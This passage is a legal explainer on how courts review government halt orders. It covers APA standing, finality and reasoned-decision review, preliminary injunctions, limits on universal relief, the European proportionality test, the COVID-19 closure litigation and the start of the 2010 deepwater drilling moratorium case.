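# Government-ordered industry halts and how courts treated them

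## What a halt order is and how a court reviews one

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop a private activity for a set time or until a condition is met. Governments have used such orders to ground airliners, shut down reactors, suspend drug trials, close restaurants and idle drilling rigs. Most firms comply and wait, but some sue, and a judge must then decide whether the officials had the power to give the order and used it properly. For federal agencies in the United States, the rules for these lawsuits come mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute on how agencies must act and how courts may check them.

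### Four designs

A moratorium is a halt order that covers a whole class of activity, no matter who carries it out. An executive agency that issues one, as the US Interior Department did for deepwater drilling in 2010, must rely on an existing statute, often one written for a different problem. The agency can act within days, but a court can then ask whether the statute authorizes the halt and why careful operators must stop along with careless ones.

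A legislature can impose the same pause by passing a law. The APA binds only agencies, so courts won't require the legislature to produce evidence supporting its vote. A firm challenging such a law must argue that it conflicts with a higher law. For instance, it could argue that the law is a taking, which is government action that the Constitution treats as acquiring private property and for which the owner must be paid. The drawback for the government is that gathering votes takes time.

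An individual order applies to one named firm, site, licence or product. The agency needs facts specific to that target, and the affected party has a stronger claim to a hearing than one member of a large class would.

The fourth design is the hold, which a regulator places on an activity that already needs its permission. The statute that created the permission usually lists the grounds for suspending it, so the parties argue less about whether the regulator has the power to impose a hold and mostly about whether the evidence justifies it.

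Any of the four can include an exit condition, which is a stated event, test or date that ends the halt. In principle, a government could use any of the four to stop a training run, the continuous computation that produces an AI model, though a hold would require a licence that the government could suspend.

### What a judge asks, and in what order

A judge first decides whether the plaintiff may sue now, which depends on standing and finality. To have standing, the plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the order caused and that a ruling could remedy. A firm named in the order can easily show this. A caterer who feeds the crews has more to prove, although lost contracts normally count as injury. On finality, the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* explains that the APA allows suits against "final agency action". In practice,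 this means that the agency has finished deciding and that its decision has legal consequences. A written stop-work order normally qualifies. A phone call, a deliberately delayed application or a letter asking the firm to pause voluntarily may not, so an informal halt can be harder to challenge than a formal one.

Congress can also limit judicial review by statute. Temporary Protected Status lets people from countries in crisis stay in the United States, and the law behind it allows "no judicial review of any determination" to grant or end it. In *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), the Supreme Court read those words broadly. They bar every challenge except a constitutional one, according to the conservative outlet RedState's *SCOTUS Wipes Away 9th Circuit Ruling Against Trump Admin in Venezuelan TPS* (2026). The case did not involve industry, but if a legislature put the same sentence into a statute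 on halts, a stopped firm would presumably have few arguments left besides constitutional ones.

The court next asks whether a statute lets the agency stop the activity. Until 2024 the agency had an advantage on that question, because under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984 judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), where fishing businesses argued that the law did not authorize the federal fisheries agency to make them bear certain costs. Judges must now use their own independent judgment on what a statute authorizes. Congress can still give an agency wide discretion in plain words, and the judge then decides where that discretion ends. But an agency can no longer win because the words are vague, which matters a good deal for halts because emergency clauses often are. The Court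 recently rejected a claimed emergency power in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), holding unlawful the tariffs that the President had imposed under a 1977 emergency-powers statute.

Judges do not always follow this sequence, and may be tempted to avoid a hard question about the statute by striking an order down for poor reasoning. Bolinder (2026) argues that a court must identify the grant of authority and decide how broad it is before it reviews the agency's reasons. The sequence matters because an agency can reissue a poorly explained order with better reasons, but cannot repair one it had no power to issue.

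Courts test an agency's reasons through arbitrary-and-capricious review. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had required carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seatbelts, then scrapped the requirement after a change of government. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary. Pierce (2026), co-author of a standard treatise on administrative law, reduces the Court's reasons to two: the agency had not considered an alternative to scrapping the whole rule, and it had relied on a factual finding that the evidence contradicted. The obvious alternative was to drop the seatbelt option and keep the airbags.

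Judges still apply the test from that case. The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) summarizes it as requiring an agency to examine the relevant data, connect the facts rationally to its decision and give a satisfactory explanation. An agency fails the test if it relied on improper factors or ignored an important aspect of the problem. Judges base their review on the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided, and disregard reasons that government lawyers think of later.

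This test is demanding but limited. A judge may not substitute a better policy for the agency's, and an agency that loses may still be able to act. The Supreme Court left the road safety agency free to reconsider the standard, or to keep or amend it along lines that the agency's own analysis supported. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for himself and three colleagues, thought part of the ruling went too far. He argued that a newly elected government may reasonably weigh the same costs and benefits differently. The same argument arises whenever a new administration stops something the previous one approved.

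Judges still use the test to strike rules down. In November 2026, federal judge F. Dennis Saylor threw out a rule limiting how long foreign students and journalists may stay in the country. According to Republic World's *US Judge Strikes Down Trump Administration Rule Restricting Stays for Foreign Students*, he found that the Department of Homeland Security had not properly assessed costs and benefits, had too little evidence for its claims about fraud and national security, and had not explored less restrictive alternatives. Officials who draft a halt order in a hurry could easily make all of these mistakes.

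Finally, courts review the agency's procedure. An agency that writes a general rule normally has to publish a draft and take comments, unless it shows good cause for skipping that step. When it acts against a single firm, the constitutional guarantee of due process normally entitles the firm to notice and a chance to answer. Where delay would be dangerous, judges accept that the firm may have to answer after the agency acts. This is the legal basis for the immediately effective order, which binds the firm as soon as it is issued and is followed by a hearing.

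### Why the first ruling often decides the case

A court working through all of this in full may need a year or more, and a temporary halt can run out first. So the firm asks at the outset for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends the government's action while the lawsuit goes on. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) it must show four things:

- it is likely to win on the merits;
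- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships tips its way;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

A ruling on a preliminary injunction can settle a dispute over a halt order long before the final judgment. Suppose a winch failure kills a diver, and a marine regulator orders all forty firms that lay undersea cable to stop for 90 days. One firm, which is paying $200,000 a day for an idle ship, sues in the first week. The judge can rule on an injunction by day 30 but will not reach a final judgment for fourteen months. If she refuses the injunction, the firm stays idle for the full 90 days and loses $18 million. Any final judgment will then concern an order that has already expired, unless the court dismisses the suit as moot first. If she grants the injunction, the firm sails on day 31, and a final judgment for the regulator cannot restore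 the 60 days of safety it wanted. In both cases, she rules on a thin record and considers only what is likely.

Irreparable harm can be hard for a business to show, because judges usually assume a later judgment can repay lost money. But the APA provides no damages against the government, so many judges accept unrecoverable losses as irreparable harm, especially when the firm might not survive.

The facts of *Winter* also matter for halts, although the roles were reversed. Environmental groups had won court-ordered limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, where at least 37 species of marine mammal live. The lower courts thought a strong legal case and a "possibility" of irreparable harm were enough for an injunction. The Supreme Court said the harm must be likely, but decided the case on the other factors. It accepted senior officers' word that two of the restrictions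 would spoil realistic training, and held that this plainly outweighed the harm to the animals and the people who study them. It never ruled on whether the Navy had broken environmental law. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, preferred a sliding scale, on which a very strong legal case can make up for less certain harm.

A government defending a halt on security grounds may therefore keep it in force even if the halt's legal basis is doubtful. I think the way the Navy won limits this, though. The Court noted that military interests do not always prevail, and the officers had given specific sworn accounts of what each restriction would do to their exercises, which is stronger evidence than a bare assertion that security requires a halt.

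Recent rulings have also strengthened the government's position when courts weigh the harm to each side. The Supreme Court has tended to find harm to the government whenever a court blocks one of its policies, and lower courts have cited its language when denying or narrowing injunctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026). Government lawyers now argue that delay causes harm, much as a halted company would. In a dispute over mail ballots, the U.S. Postal Service's *Supplemental Brief in Support of Application for Stay* (2026) relied on an August 2026 order. By the government's account, the Court found irreparable harm in that order because an ordinary appeal would come too late for the midterm elections.

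### How far a win reaches

If the cable firm gets its injunction, it may not protect the other thirty-nine firms. Before June 2025, a judge might have suspended the moratorium for everyone. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), which arose from the President's order restricting birthright citizenship, six justices held that such universal injunctions likely exceed the authority that Congress gave the federal courts in 1789. Courts of that era gave relief to the parties before them. A judge may still give each plaintiff with standing "complete relief", even if that incidentally benefits outsiders.

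This changes nothing for an individual order, which binds only the firm that sues. It could change a lot for a moratorium, because the thirty-nine would stay in port until they sued as well.

Sohoni (2026) lists ways around this that the Court left open, including class actions, suits by associations and states, and universal remedies under the APA itself. The last of these matters most for halts. The APA directs a court to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and on the traditional reading this means the court vacates the action, so that it loses all legal effect for everyone. An APA stay does the same provisionally. The National Law Review's *District Court Stays Planned USDA Reorganization* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a federal court in California stayed a reorganization of the Department of Agriculture and refused to limit the relief to the plaintiffs. The court reasoned that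 it needed a universal stay to keep full relief possible at the end of the case.

That same month the government asked the Supreme Court to hold that the APA does not authorize universal vacatur, or that judges should at least treat it as discretionary. The law firm WilmerHale warns in *Universal Vacatur Returns To The Supreme Court* (2026) that if the Court takes the case and agrees, businesses may no longer be able to rely on someone else's successful challenge. The government is far from certain to win, since Chief Justice John Roberts called a similar argument "fairly radical" at a hearing some years ago. The outcome matters most to firms that an order hurts but does not regulate. Nachmany points out in *Vacatur as Complete Relief* (2025) that if "set aside" only means that a court disregards a rule when the government enforces it against someone, third parties whom the rule does not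 regulate may have no remedy. The caterer is in that position because the government will never enforce a cable-laying ban against her.

So far *CASA* has changed less than many lawyers predicted. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 nationwide injunctions in the five months before the ruling. A year later, 14 of them were still in force, and courts had issued 16 new ones. The count excludes stays and vacaturs under the APA unless an injunction came with them, and some plaintiffs have probably moved to those remedies.

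### The European test

Courts in the European Union and in many of its member states also ask whether the halt was proportionate. The measure must be suitable for its aim, no milder measure would have worked as well, and its burdens must not be excessive for what it achieves. The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to a ban on an economic activity, the use of certain hormones in livestock farming, in its 1990 *Fedesa* ruling.

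If only three of the forty firms in the cable example used the faulty winch, an American judge applying *State Farm* would ask whether the regulator considered stopping just those three and gave a sensible reason for rejecting the idea. If it did, it would probably win on this point. A European judge would ask whether stopping the three would in fact have been enough, rather than only whether the regulator had considered it. That test is much stricter on paper, but in practice European judges leave wide room to legislators and regulators who act under scientific uncertainty. In *Fedesa*, the Court said that it would annul such a measure only if it was manifestly inappropriate. Courts in the two systems may therefore disagree less often than the difference between their tests suggests.

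Several halts fit more than one of the four designs. The table places each by the legal form in which it reached the firms.

| Design | Halts |
|---|---|
| Moratorium by an executive agency or official | COVID-19 business closures; the 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium |
| Halt made by a legislature | State and local pauses on cryptocurrency mines and data centers |
| Individual order | Stop orders to offshore wind projects; Germany's 2011 orders to its oldest reactors; is-informed letters, in which the US Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction |
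| Hold under a licence | Aircraft groundings; US reactor shutdown orders; clinical holds by the Food and Drug Administration on drug trials |

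## Finding a legal power wide enough: the COVID-19 closures

When COVID-19 reached the United States in early 2020, governors and health agencies closed businesses under statutes that were often decades old, few of which mentioned closing a whole economy. The resulting lawsuits produced many rulings on whether a statute authorized a halt order. Judges found that several prominent orders exceeded the statutes behind them, while accepting that the emergency was real.

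### The eviction moratorium

In March 2020 Congress banned evictions for 120 days from properties that had federal assistance or federally backed loans, and it let the ban lapse in July. In September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, issued a moratorium covering all residential property nationwide. Violators faced up to a year in jail and a $250,000 fine. Congress extended this moratorium by a month, and the CDC extended it three times after that, through July 2021. Three days after it expired, the agency issued a nearly identical one for counties with high infection rates.

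The CDC relied on section 361(a) of the Public Health Service Act of 1944. Its first sentence authorizes regulations that officials judge "necessary to prevent the introduction, transmission, or spread of communicable diseases". The second lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals or articles, and ends with "other measures".

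In August 2021 the Supreme Court ended the eviction moratorium in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, with three justices dissenting. The majority read the list in the statute's second sentence as a guide to what the first sentence allows. Every measure on the list identifies, isolates or destroys the disease itself. An eviction spreads disease between states only if the tenant moves across a state line while infected, and the majority thought that link too indirect.

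Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, read the second sentence as adding powers over property. He cited a drafter of the law who had told Congress in 1944 that the sentence was meant to authorize such steps expressly. He also noted that the CDC may quarantine people, which arguably restricts them more than a limit on evictions restricts landlords.

The majority said the government would lose even if the text were ambiguous, because under the major-questions doctrine courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over matters of vast economic and political significance. The moratorium covered at least 80% of the country and between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction, and it reached into landlord-tenant law, which belongs mainly to the states. It also had no real precedent, since the CDC and its predecessors had mostly used section 361(a) to quarantine infected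 people and to ban the sale of animals that carry disease, such as small turtles with salmonella. The only limit the government could name was that the CDC must consider a measure necessary, and the Court asked whether the agency could then order free grocery deliveries for the sick.

This argument is a greater threat to a moratorium on a whole industry than to an order that idles one plant, which is much less likely to raise a question of national significance. An industry-wide halt is almost inevitably expensive, and an agency that relies on an old emergency clause to impose one will usually be the first to use the clause that way.

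Breyer's best reply was that Congress itself had extended the moratorium in December 2020, in a law that described it as issued under section 361. The majority gave more weight to Congress's failure to pass new legislation in the summer of 2021, when it knew that a further extension would probably require it.

The moratorium lasted almost a year despite its weak legal basis. In May 2021 a district court ruled it unlawful but suspended its own judgment during the appeal, and in June the Supreme Court refused to lift that suspension. Justice Brett Kavanaugh cast the deciding vote. He thought the CDC had exceeded its power, but he voted to keep the suspension because the moratorium had only a few weeks left and that time would help the states hand out rental assistance. Landlords separately sued for compensation.

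### Cruise ships

The CDC also used section 361(a) to keep cruise ships in port. The industry's main trade group suspended sailings voluntarily on March 13, 2020, and the CDC's no-sail order followed the next day for any ship that had not stopped. After three extensions, the agency replaced it at the end of October with a "conditional sailing order", under which a ship could return to service in four phases:

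- the operator set up a laboratory on board to test the crew;
- the ship made a simulated voyage, once the CDC had approved agreements with ports and health care providers;
- the operator applied for a certificate at least 60 days before carrying passengers;
- the ship carried passengers on restricted voyages of no more than seven days.

The halt formally had an exit condition, but the CDC could change the phases at any time. Operators complained that for months it gave them almost no instructions for the simulated voyages. By early June 2021, only two of an estimated 59 eligible ships had certificates.

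The state of Florida, rather than a cruise line, was the plaintiff in *State of Florida v. Becerra* (2021). It had standing partly because it had paid about $20 million in unemployment benefits to former cruise workers since the pandemic began, compared with less than $500,000 in a normal year. In June 2021 Judge Steven Merryday of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida granted a preliminary injunction.

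The government had a better argument in the cruise ship case than in the eviction case, because quarantine officers have inspected and detained ships for centuries. The CDC described its order as a condition on "free pratique", the traditional permission for a ship to enter a port and begin business. It also argued that the statute allowed it to destroy infected "articles", that a cruise ship was such an article, and that conditions on sailing were therefore the milder measure.

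Merryday rejected both points. He thought that no ordinary reader would call a 40,000-ton vessel an article, and that the history weakened the agency's case. Officials had rarely detained ships, and almost always only for a disease's incubation period, typically five to twenty days, whereas the CDC had stopped an entire industry for fifteen months.

The appeal did little to clarify the law. A panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, voted 2–1 on July 17 to block the injunction, then reversed itself within a week (Shepardson, *U.S. Court Reverses Course (Again) On Florida's Suspension of CDC Cruise Restrictions*, 2021). In its second order, the court explained only that the government had not shown it was entitled to a stay (*State of Florida v. Secretary, Department of Health and Human Services*, 2021). Florida then withdrew an application to the Supreme Court.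 The ABA Journal cited reports that the injunction applied only in Florida. The CDC eventually let its cruise order expire, and the state moved to end the case (Florida Attorney General, *AG Moody Wins Legal Battle on Cruise Industry Lockdown*, 2022).

*Florida v. Becerra* is only a trial judge's preliminary ruling, but the Supreme Court's similar reading of section 361(a) two months later adds to its weight.

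### The vaccine-or-test rule

In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, told employers with 100 or more workers to require either vaccination or weekly tests and masks. OSHA too was using an emergency clause, though for a mandate rather than a halt. The clause lets OSHA issue a temporary standard, meant to last about six months, without the usual public comments when workers face "grave danger" from toxic substances or "new hazards".

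In *NFIB v. OSHA* (January 2022), six justices blocked the rule ten weeks after OSHA issued it. They held that the statute covers the hazards of work, whereas people also catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sports events. The Court left room for narrower rules, such as rules for laboratories that handle the virus or unusually cramped workplaces. Adler, Parmet and colleagues (2024) report in *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* that lower courts later used the major-questions doctrine to block the CDC's mask requirement on public transport and vaccine mandates for federal employees and contractors.

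On the same day, however, the Court voted 5–4 to let the government require vaccination for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money. Congress had told the health secretary to set health and safety conditions for those facilities. The two rulings suggest that an agency has more room to add a condition to an existing relationship than to regulate the economy at large.

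### Wisconsin and Michigan

State governments have a general power to protect public health, known as the police power, while a federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. But state officials also need authority from a statute, and two state supreme courts found that officials had claimed more power than their statutes could lawfully give them.

In *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (May 2020), the legislature sued Andrea Palm, the state's top health official. In April she had extended the state's stay-at-home order, which also closed nonessential businesses, to May 26. A state statute let her department take "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases", but the court struck the order down 4–3, about seven weeks after the state first told people to stay at home.

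The court gave two grounds. The order was a general rule, so Palm should have used the state's rulemaking procedure, which has an emergency version. The statute also did not allow her to confine people to their homes or close businesses in this way. The court left her closure of the schools in place because a different sentence of the statute expressly allowed the department to close schools.

Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, relied on two statutes. A 1976 law let her declare an emergency but required the legislature's approval to continue it past 28 days. The legislature extended the emergency through April 30, 2020, but refused to extend it again. Whitmer ended the emergency that day and immediately declared a new one. A 1945 law, which set no time limit, let a governor issue "reasonable orders" that she "considers necessary" to protect life and property.

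Medical practices that could not perform nonessential procedures sued, along with a patient, and a federal judge asked the state supreme court what the two laws meant. *In re Certified Questions* (October 2020) held unanimously that the 1976 law gave Whitmer no power after April 30. The court split 4–3 on the 1945 law. The majority thought the law was broad enough to cover her orders, and struck it down because of that breadth. A legislature may not delegate its lawmaking power without setting real standards, and the majority found almost none in the words "reasonable" and "necessary", especially for a power that could last indefinitely.

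Michigan's government could not rely on either reading of the 1945 law, because a narrow one would not have covered the closures and a broad one made the law unconstitutional. The ruling had less practical effect than it might seem, since the state health department reissued many of the restrictions under the public health code within days.

A Missouri trial judge went further in November 2021 and held that local health departments' orders against COVID-19 violated the state constitution. The attorney general, who might have been expected to defend the state's rules, did not appeal. One county stopped investigating an outbreak of another respiratory virus at a daycare centre, according to *Engaging Community-Based Organizations to Address Barriers in Public Health Programs*.

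### The closures that courts upheld

On March 19, 2020, Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, closed the premises of every business that his administration did not consider "life-sustaining". The plaintiffs in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* included a golf course, an estate agent and the campaign committee of Danny DeVito, a candidate for the state legislature (not the actor). The state supreme court took the case directly and upheld the order on April 13.

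The state's emergency code let the governor control the movement of people and "the occupancy of premises" in a disaster area. The plaintiffs argued that a pandemic was not a disaster under the statute, which listed hurricanes, floods, fires and similar events, and then any "other catastrophe" that causes suffering or possible loss of life. They said the general phrase should cover only events like those listed, an argument close to the one that later succeeded against the CDC. The Pennsylvania court replied that the listed events had little in common except the damage they do, and that a pandemic does such damage too. It also treated the whole state as the disaster area, since the virus could spread wherever people met.

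Massachusetts courts faced a similar dispute over a Cold War civil defense law that covered fires, floods, earthquakes and "other natural causes". In December 2020, about nine months after the first closures, the state's Supreme Judicial Court held in *Dawn Desrosiers & others vs. The Governor* that a pandemic was a natural cause under the law, and upheld the governor's orders.

In both states the vague words described the emergency, while in the CDC and Wisconsin cases they described what officials could do about it. Judges may find it easier to accept that a legislature failed to foresee a particular disaster than that it authorized a particular remedy without naming it. Pennsylvania's governor did not need a catch-all for the remedy, because the power to control who may occupy premises is very nearly a power to close them. *NFIB v. OSHA* fits this pattern badly, because "new hazards" describes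 the danger and the Court still read it narrowly.

Adler and colleagues found that most state courts, like these, continued to read public health powers broadly. They also list Pennsylvania's supreme court among those that found a health order exceeded the power delegated. They presumably mean its December 2021 ruling against a mask order for schools, since the court upheld the order in *DeVito*.

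### Deference from *Jacobson*, and how it faded

Plaintiffs who could not show that an official lacked power usually argued that the order violated their constitutional rights. Early in the pandemic, judges often responded by citing *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Massachusetts had let local health boards require smallpox vaccination, and Henning Jacobson, a pastor in Cambridge, was fined $5 for refusing. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement and said that courts should strike down a health measure only if it had no real or substantial relation to public health or plainly invaded protected rights.

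The Court developed most of its modern tests for constitutional rights after 1905, so judges in 2020 had to decide how much of *Jacobson* still applied. *Police Power in the Time of COVID-19* (2023) identifies three approaches in their rulings. Under the one most favorable to officials, the ordinary tests did not apply during the emergency. Chief Justice John Roberts was deferential in May 2020, when the Supreme Court denied a California church's request for relief. He wrote that judges lack the expertise to second-guess elected officials who stay within broad limits. *Lessons From Justices' Evolving Approach To COVID Rulings* (Shapiro and Moccia, 2022) recounts that the Court also denied a Nevada church's request two months later and sided with officials in disputes over prison safety.

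*Jacobson* could not, however, supply a power that a statute lacked. The Massachusetts legislature had clearly authorized compulsory vaccination, and Jacobson argued that it had no right to do so. The precedent could support Pennsylvania's governor once the court had found his power in the emergency code, but it gave the CDC little help in showing that it had power over evictions.

The deference faded after Justice Amy Coney Barrett replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in October 2020. A month later, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the Court voted 5–4 to block New York's limits of 10 or 25 worshippers in areas with many infections, where some businesses had no such limit. The majority applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its rule is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. In *Tandon v. Newsom* (April 2021), the Court blocked California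 from enforcing its limit on home gatherings against people who wanted to meet for Bible study. It held that strict scrutiny applies whenever a state treats any comparable secular activity better than religious activity.

Adler and colleagues object that in both cases the Court neither deferred to health officials nor considered the scientific evidence. Their criticism has merit, because whether shopping and worship are comparable depends partly on how the virus spreads in each setting.

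Most firms gained little from these rulings. A closed restaurant could complain that supermarkets were open, but a state needs only a rational reason to treat two businesses differently. Piatt explains in *A Balancing Act* that courts struck down hundreds of regulations in the name of economic liberty between 1897 and 1937, but she thinks the Supreme Court is unlikely to return to that approach. According to *Lochner Under Lockdown*, as the pandemic wore on, courts began striking down closure and distancing rules that affected rights such as protest, prayer, travel, gun purchases and abortion. A gun shop could therefore invoke its customers' constitutional rights, an argument that a gym did not have.

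### Two challenges that ended without a lasting ruling

One federal judge, William Stickman, sided with ordinary businesses in *County of Butler v. Wolf* (September 2020). He declined to apply *Jacobson*'s deference to the Pennsylvania closures, which the state supreme court had upheld in April, and found them unconstitutional. He noted that officials had never settled on a fixed definition of "life-sustaining" and that large chains could keep selling goods that smaller shops had to stop selling. He also struck down the state's limits on gatherings.

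By then most of the businesses had reopened. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, suspended Stickman's ruling on October 1. In August 2021 it threw out the judgment and dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether he was right. The orders had expired, and in May 2021 voters had amended the state constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

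The carmaker Tesla stopped production at its factory in Fremont, California, in March 2020 under an Alameda County order. State law let the county's health officer take "any preventive measure that may be necessary" during an emergency. Tesla sued on May 9, arguing mainly that the governor's statewide order allowed factories like its own to operate and that the county could not override it. Two days later its chief executive, Elon Musk, restarted production in defiance of the county. The county soon accepted a reopening plan, and Tesla dropped the suit on May 20. No court decided whether the county's power extended to the factory, so the outcome is better evidence of Tesla's bargaining position than of the order's validity.

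### What the counts show

Several research teams have counted COVID-19 rulings, but their figures measure different things. Michelle Mello, David Jiang and Wendy Parmet searched for decisions from March 2020 to March 2023 in which a challenger won on at least one claim. Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that they found 112 wins, and that more than 1,000 lawsuits were brought overall. The winners relied mostly on religious liberty or the argument that an official had exceeded a power granted by the legislature. Because the team studied only wins, its data show which arguments succeeded but not how often each one failed.

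Mello criticizes the courts' narrow reading of emergency statutes. She argues that legislatures write phrases like "other measures" because they cannot predict what an emergency will require, and that the Supreme Court treated that phrase as meaningless. But the government offered the Court no other limit on the phrase, which makes her position harder to defend. A reading that covered only the measures needed to stop infected people from travelling, for example, might have kept some of the flexibility without allowing a ban on evictions.

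In *Constitutional Challenges to Public Health Orders in Federal Courts*, Mok and Posner (2022) examined non-religious civil-liberties challenges up to January 27, 2022, and found that governments lost 14.2% of the cases. Republican appointees were more likely to rule for challengers on gun and property rights, and Democratic appointees on abortion. A firm claiming a violation of its property rights may therefore have better odds before Republican appointees than the overall rate suggests.

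Outside the United States, courts intervened more often in the rulings that researchers could find. In *Global Judicial Opinions Regarding Government-Issued COVID-19 Mitigation Measures*, Clodfelter, Caron and colleagues collected 64 opinions from 23 countries, all from March to August 2020. The court required at least one change in 39 of them, including 9 of the 18 on distancing, a category that includes business and school closures. The team could use only published opinions, mainly from constitutional courts, and it counted orders for governments to do more as well as orders to stop, so these figures do not measure how often challenges to closures succeed.

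Germany shows how much the choice of cases matters. One of the 64 opinions came from its Federal Constitutional Court, which required officials to consider exceptions to a ban on religious services during Ramadan. But that court's annual report of March 2021 listed 880 proceedings about the pandemic. *Proportionality, Evidence and the COVID-19-Jurisprudence in Germany* reports that the court rejected many of them, some on formal grounds and others because of the state's duty to protect life.

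### Did courts turn against long or uneven orders?

In the leading cases on official power, courts did not consistently uphold newer orders and strike down older ones. This differs from a common account, in which judges tolerated early, short and general orders, then lost patience with orders that dragged on or treated similar activities differently. Early observers did see deference, and Gable (2020) wrote that August that governments had won most challenges to closures and limits on movement.

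| Case | Words the government relied on | Time from the first order to the ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeVito* (Pennsylvania) | "the occupancy of premises"; "other catastrophe" | Under 4 weeks | Upheld |
| *Palm* (Wisconsin) | "all emergency measures necessary" | About 7 weeks | Struck down |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* | "grave danger"; "new hazards" | 10 weeks | Blocked |
| *Certified Questions* (Michigan) | "reasonable orders" | Over 6 months | Struck down |
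| *Desrosiers* (Massachusetts) | "other natural causes" | About 9 months | Upheld |
| *Alabama Realtors* | "other measures" | Nearly 12 months | Struck down |
| *Florida v. Becerra* | "other measures" | 15 months | Blocked in Florida |

The Wisconsin order and the OSHA rule failed within weeks, while the Massachusetts orders survived after nine months. Seven prominent cases are too few to establish whether rulings changed over time, but the counts also show no sharp change in nonreligious cases. Posner's draft of *Constitutional Challenges to Public Health Orders in Federal Courts* covered cases up to June 29, 2021, and put the government's loss rate at 13.7%. Seven months later the rate was 14.2%. Both figures are running totals, so a change in the newest rulings would affect them only slightly. If the later count had a quarter more cases, for example, governments would have lost about 16%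 of the added ones, a small rise from 13.7%.

The length of an order did matter indirectly. In June 2021, Kavanaugh voted to leave the eviction moratorium in place because it was about to end. Michigan's court held the 1945 law unconstitutional partly because it set no time limit. In Florida, the judge treated fifteen months in port as evidence that the CDC was claiming a different power from the one Congress had given it in 1944.

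The challengers who won by arguing that a closure order treated them unequally were mainly worshippers. Business owners who made the same argument usually lost, and Stickman's ruling in their favour was later vacated. Businesses generally had more success arguing that the official lacked the power to order the closure.

Legislatures have since rewritten many of the statutes behind these orders. At least 25 states passed laws that curb the powers of public health officials, according to ChangeLab Solutions' *Consequences of COVID-Era Judicial Decisions & Public Health–Related Laws*. In those states, a court may judge a future closure order under a narrower statute than the one that applied in 2020.

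## Stating reasons that fit the order: the 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium

Many of the officials who lost COVID-19 cases had relied on statutes that did not clearly let them close businesses. The US Interior Department had a stronger legal basis when it halted deepwater drilling in 2010, because the law on offshore oil expressly allowed it to suspend operations. A judge blocked the order in less than four weeks, ruling that the department had not explained why the danger called for such a broad halt. The department then issued much the same order with fuller reasons, and no court ever decided whether the second order was lawful.

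### The explosion and the order

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded 52 miles offshore, in almost 5,000 feet of water, while its crew was preparing to temporarily abandon a new BP well. Eleven workers died, and the rig sank two days later. Oil poured from the seabed for almost three months. *The Gulf Deepwater Drilling Moratorium Litigation* (Drew, 2010) gives an estimate of 4.9 million barrels.

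President Barack Obama gave Interior Secretary Ken Salazar 30 days to report on what extra precautions offshore drilling needed. Salazar's department published its safety report on May 27. In the executive summary, it recommended a six-month moratorium on permits for new wells drilled from floating rigs, and that such rigs immediately stop drilling the 33 wells they had under way in the Gulf of Mexico. Southwick (2013), an appeals judge who later reviewed part of the dispute, pointed out in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* that the six-month moratorium appeared only in that summary.

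On May 28, Salazar signed a one-page memorandum ordering the halt. Two days later the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, sent leaseholders a notice that defined "deepwater" as anything deeper than 500 feet. Companies held roughly 4,500 active leases in those waters. The agency also wrote individually to the operators of the 33 wells, so the halt was both a general moratorium and a set of individual orders. The halt did not affect oil production from finished wells, and BP could keep drilling the relief wells to stop the spill.

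Under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the Interior Secretary must write rules for suspending any operation under a lease or permit when there is a "threat of serious, irreparable, or immediate harm or damage" to life, property, mineral deposits or the environment. The three adjectives are alternatives, so a threat of serious harm is enough even if the harm is not immediate. The department's regulations also allow a suspension when firms need time to install safety or environmental equipment. Salazar invoked both grounds. Congress had named suspension as the remedy, so he did not have to rely on a catch-all phrase like the one the CDC used to ban evictions.

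### The firms that sued

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for deepwater rigs, sued on June 7 with about 40 other companies. The named plaintiffs included shipyards and vessel owners, and none appeared to hold a lease the order covered.

The government's lawyers questioned whether such firms had standing. They also argued that the drilling statute required 60 days' written notice before a lawsuit, a wait that would have taken up a third of the six-month moratorium. Judge Martin Feldman of the federal trial court in New Orleans let the case go ahead. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), he reasoned that the firms were suing under the APA, which has no such waiting period, and that some of them had already lost contracts because of the moratorium.

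### Why Feldman blocked the order

Feldman heard argument on June 21 and granted a preliminary injunction the next day. He accepted that the safety report supported new regulations and a better safety culture, but he found no reason in it to stop every deepwater rig for six months.

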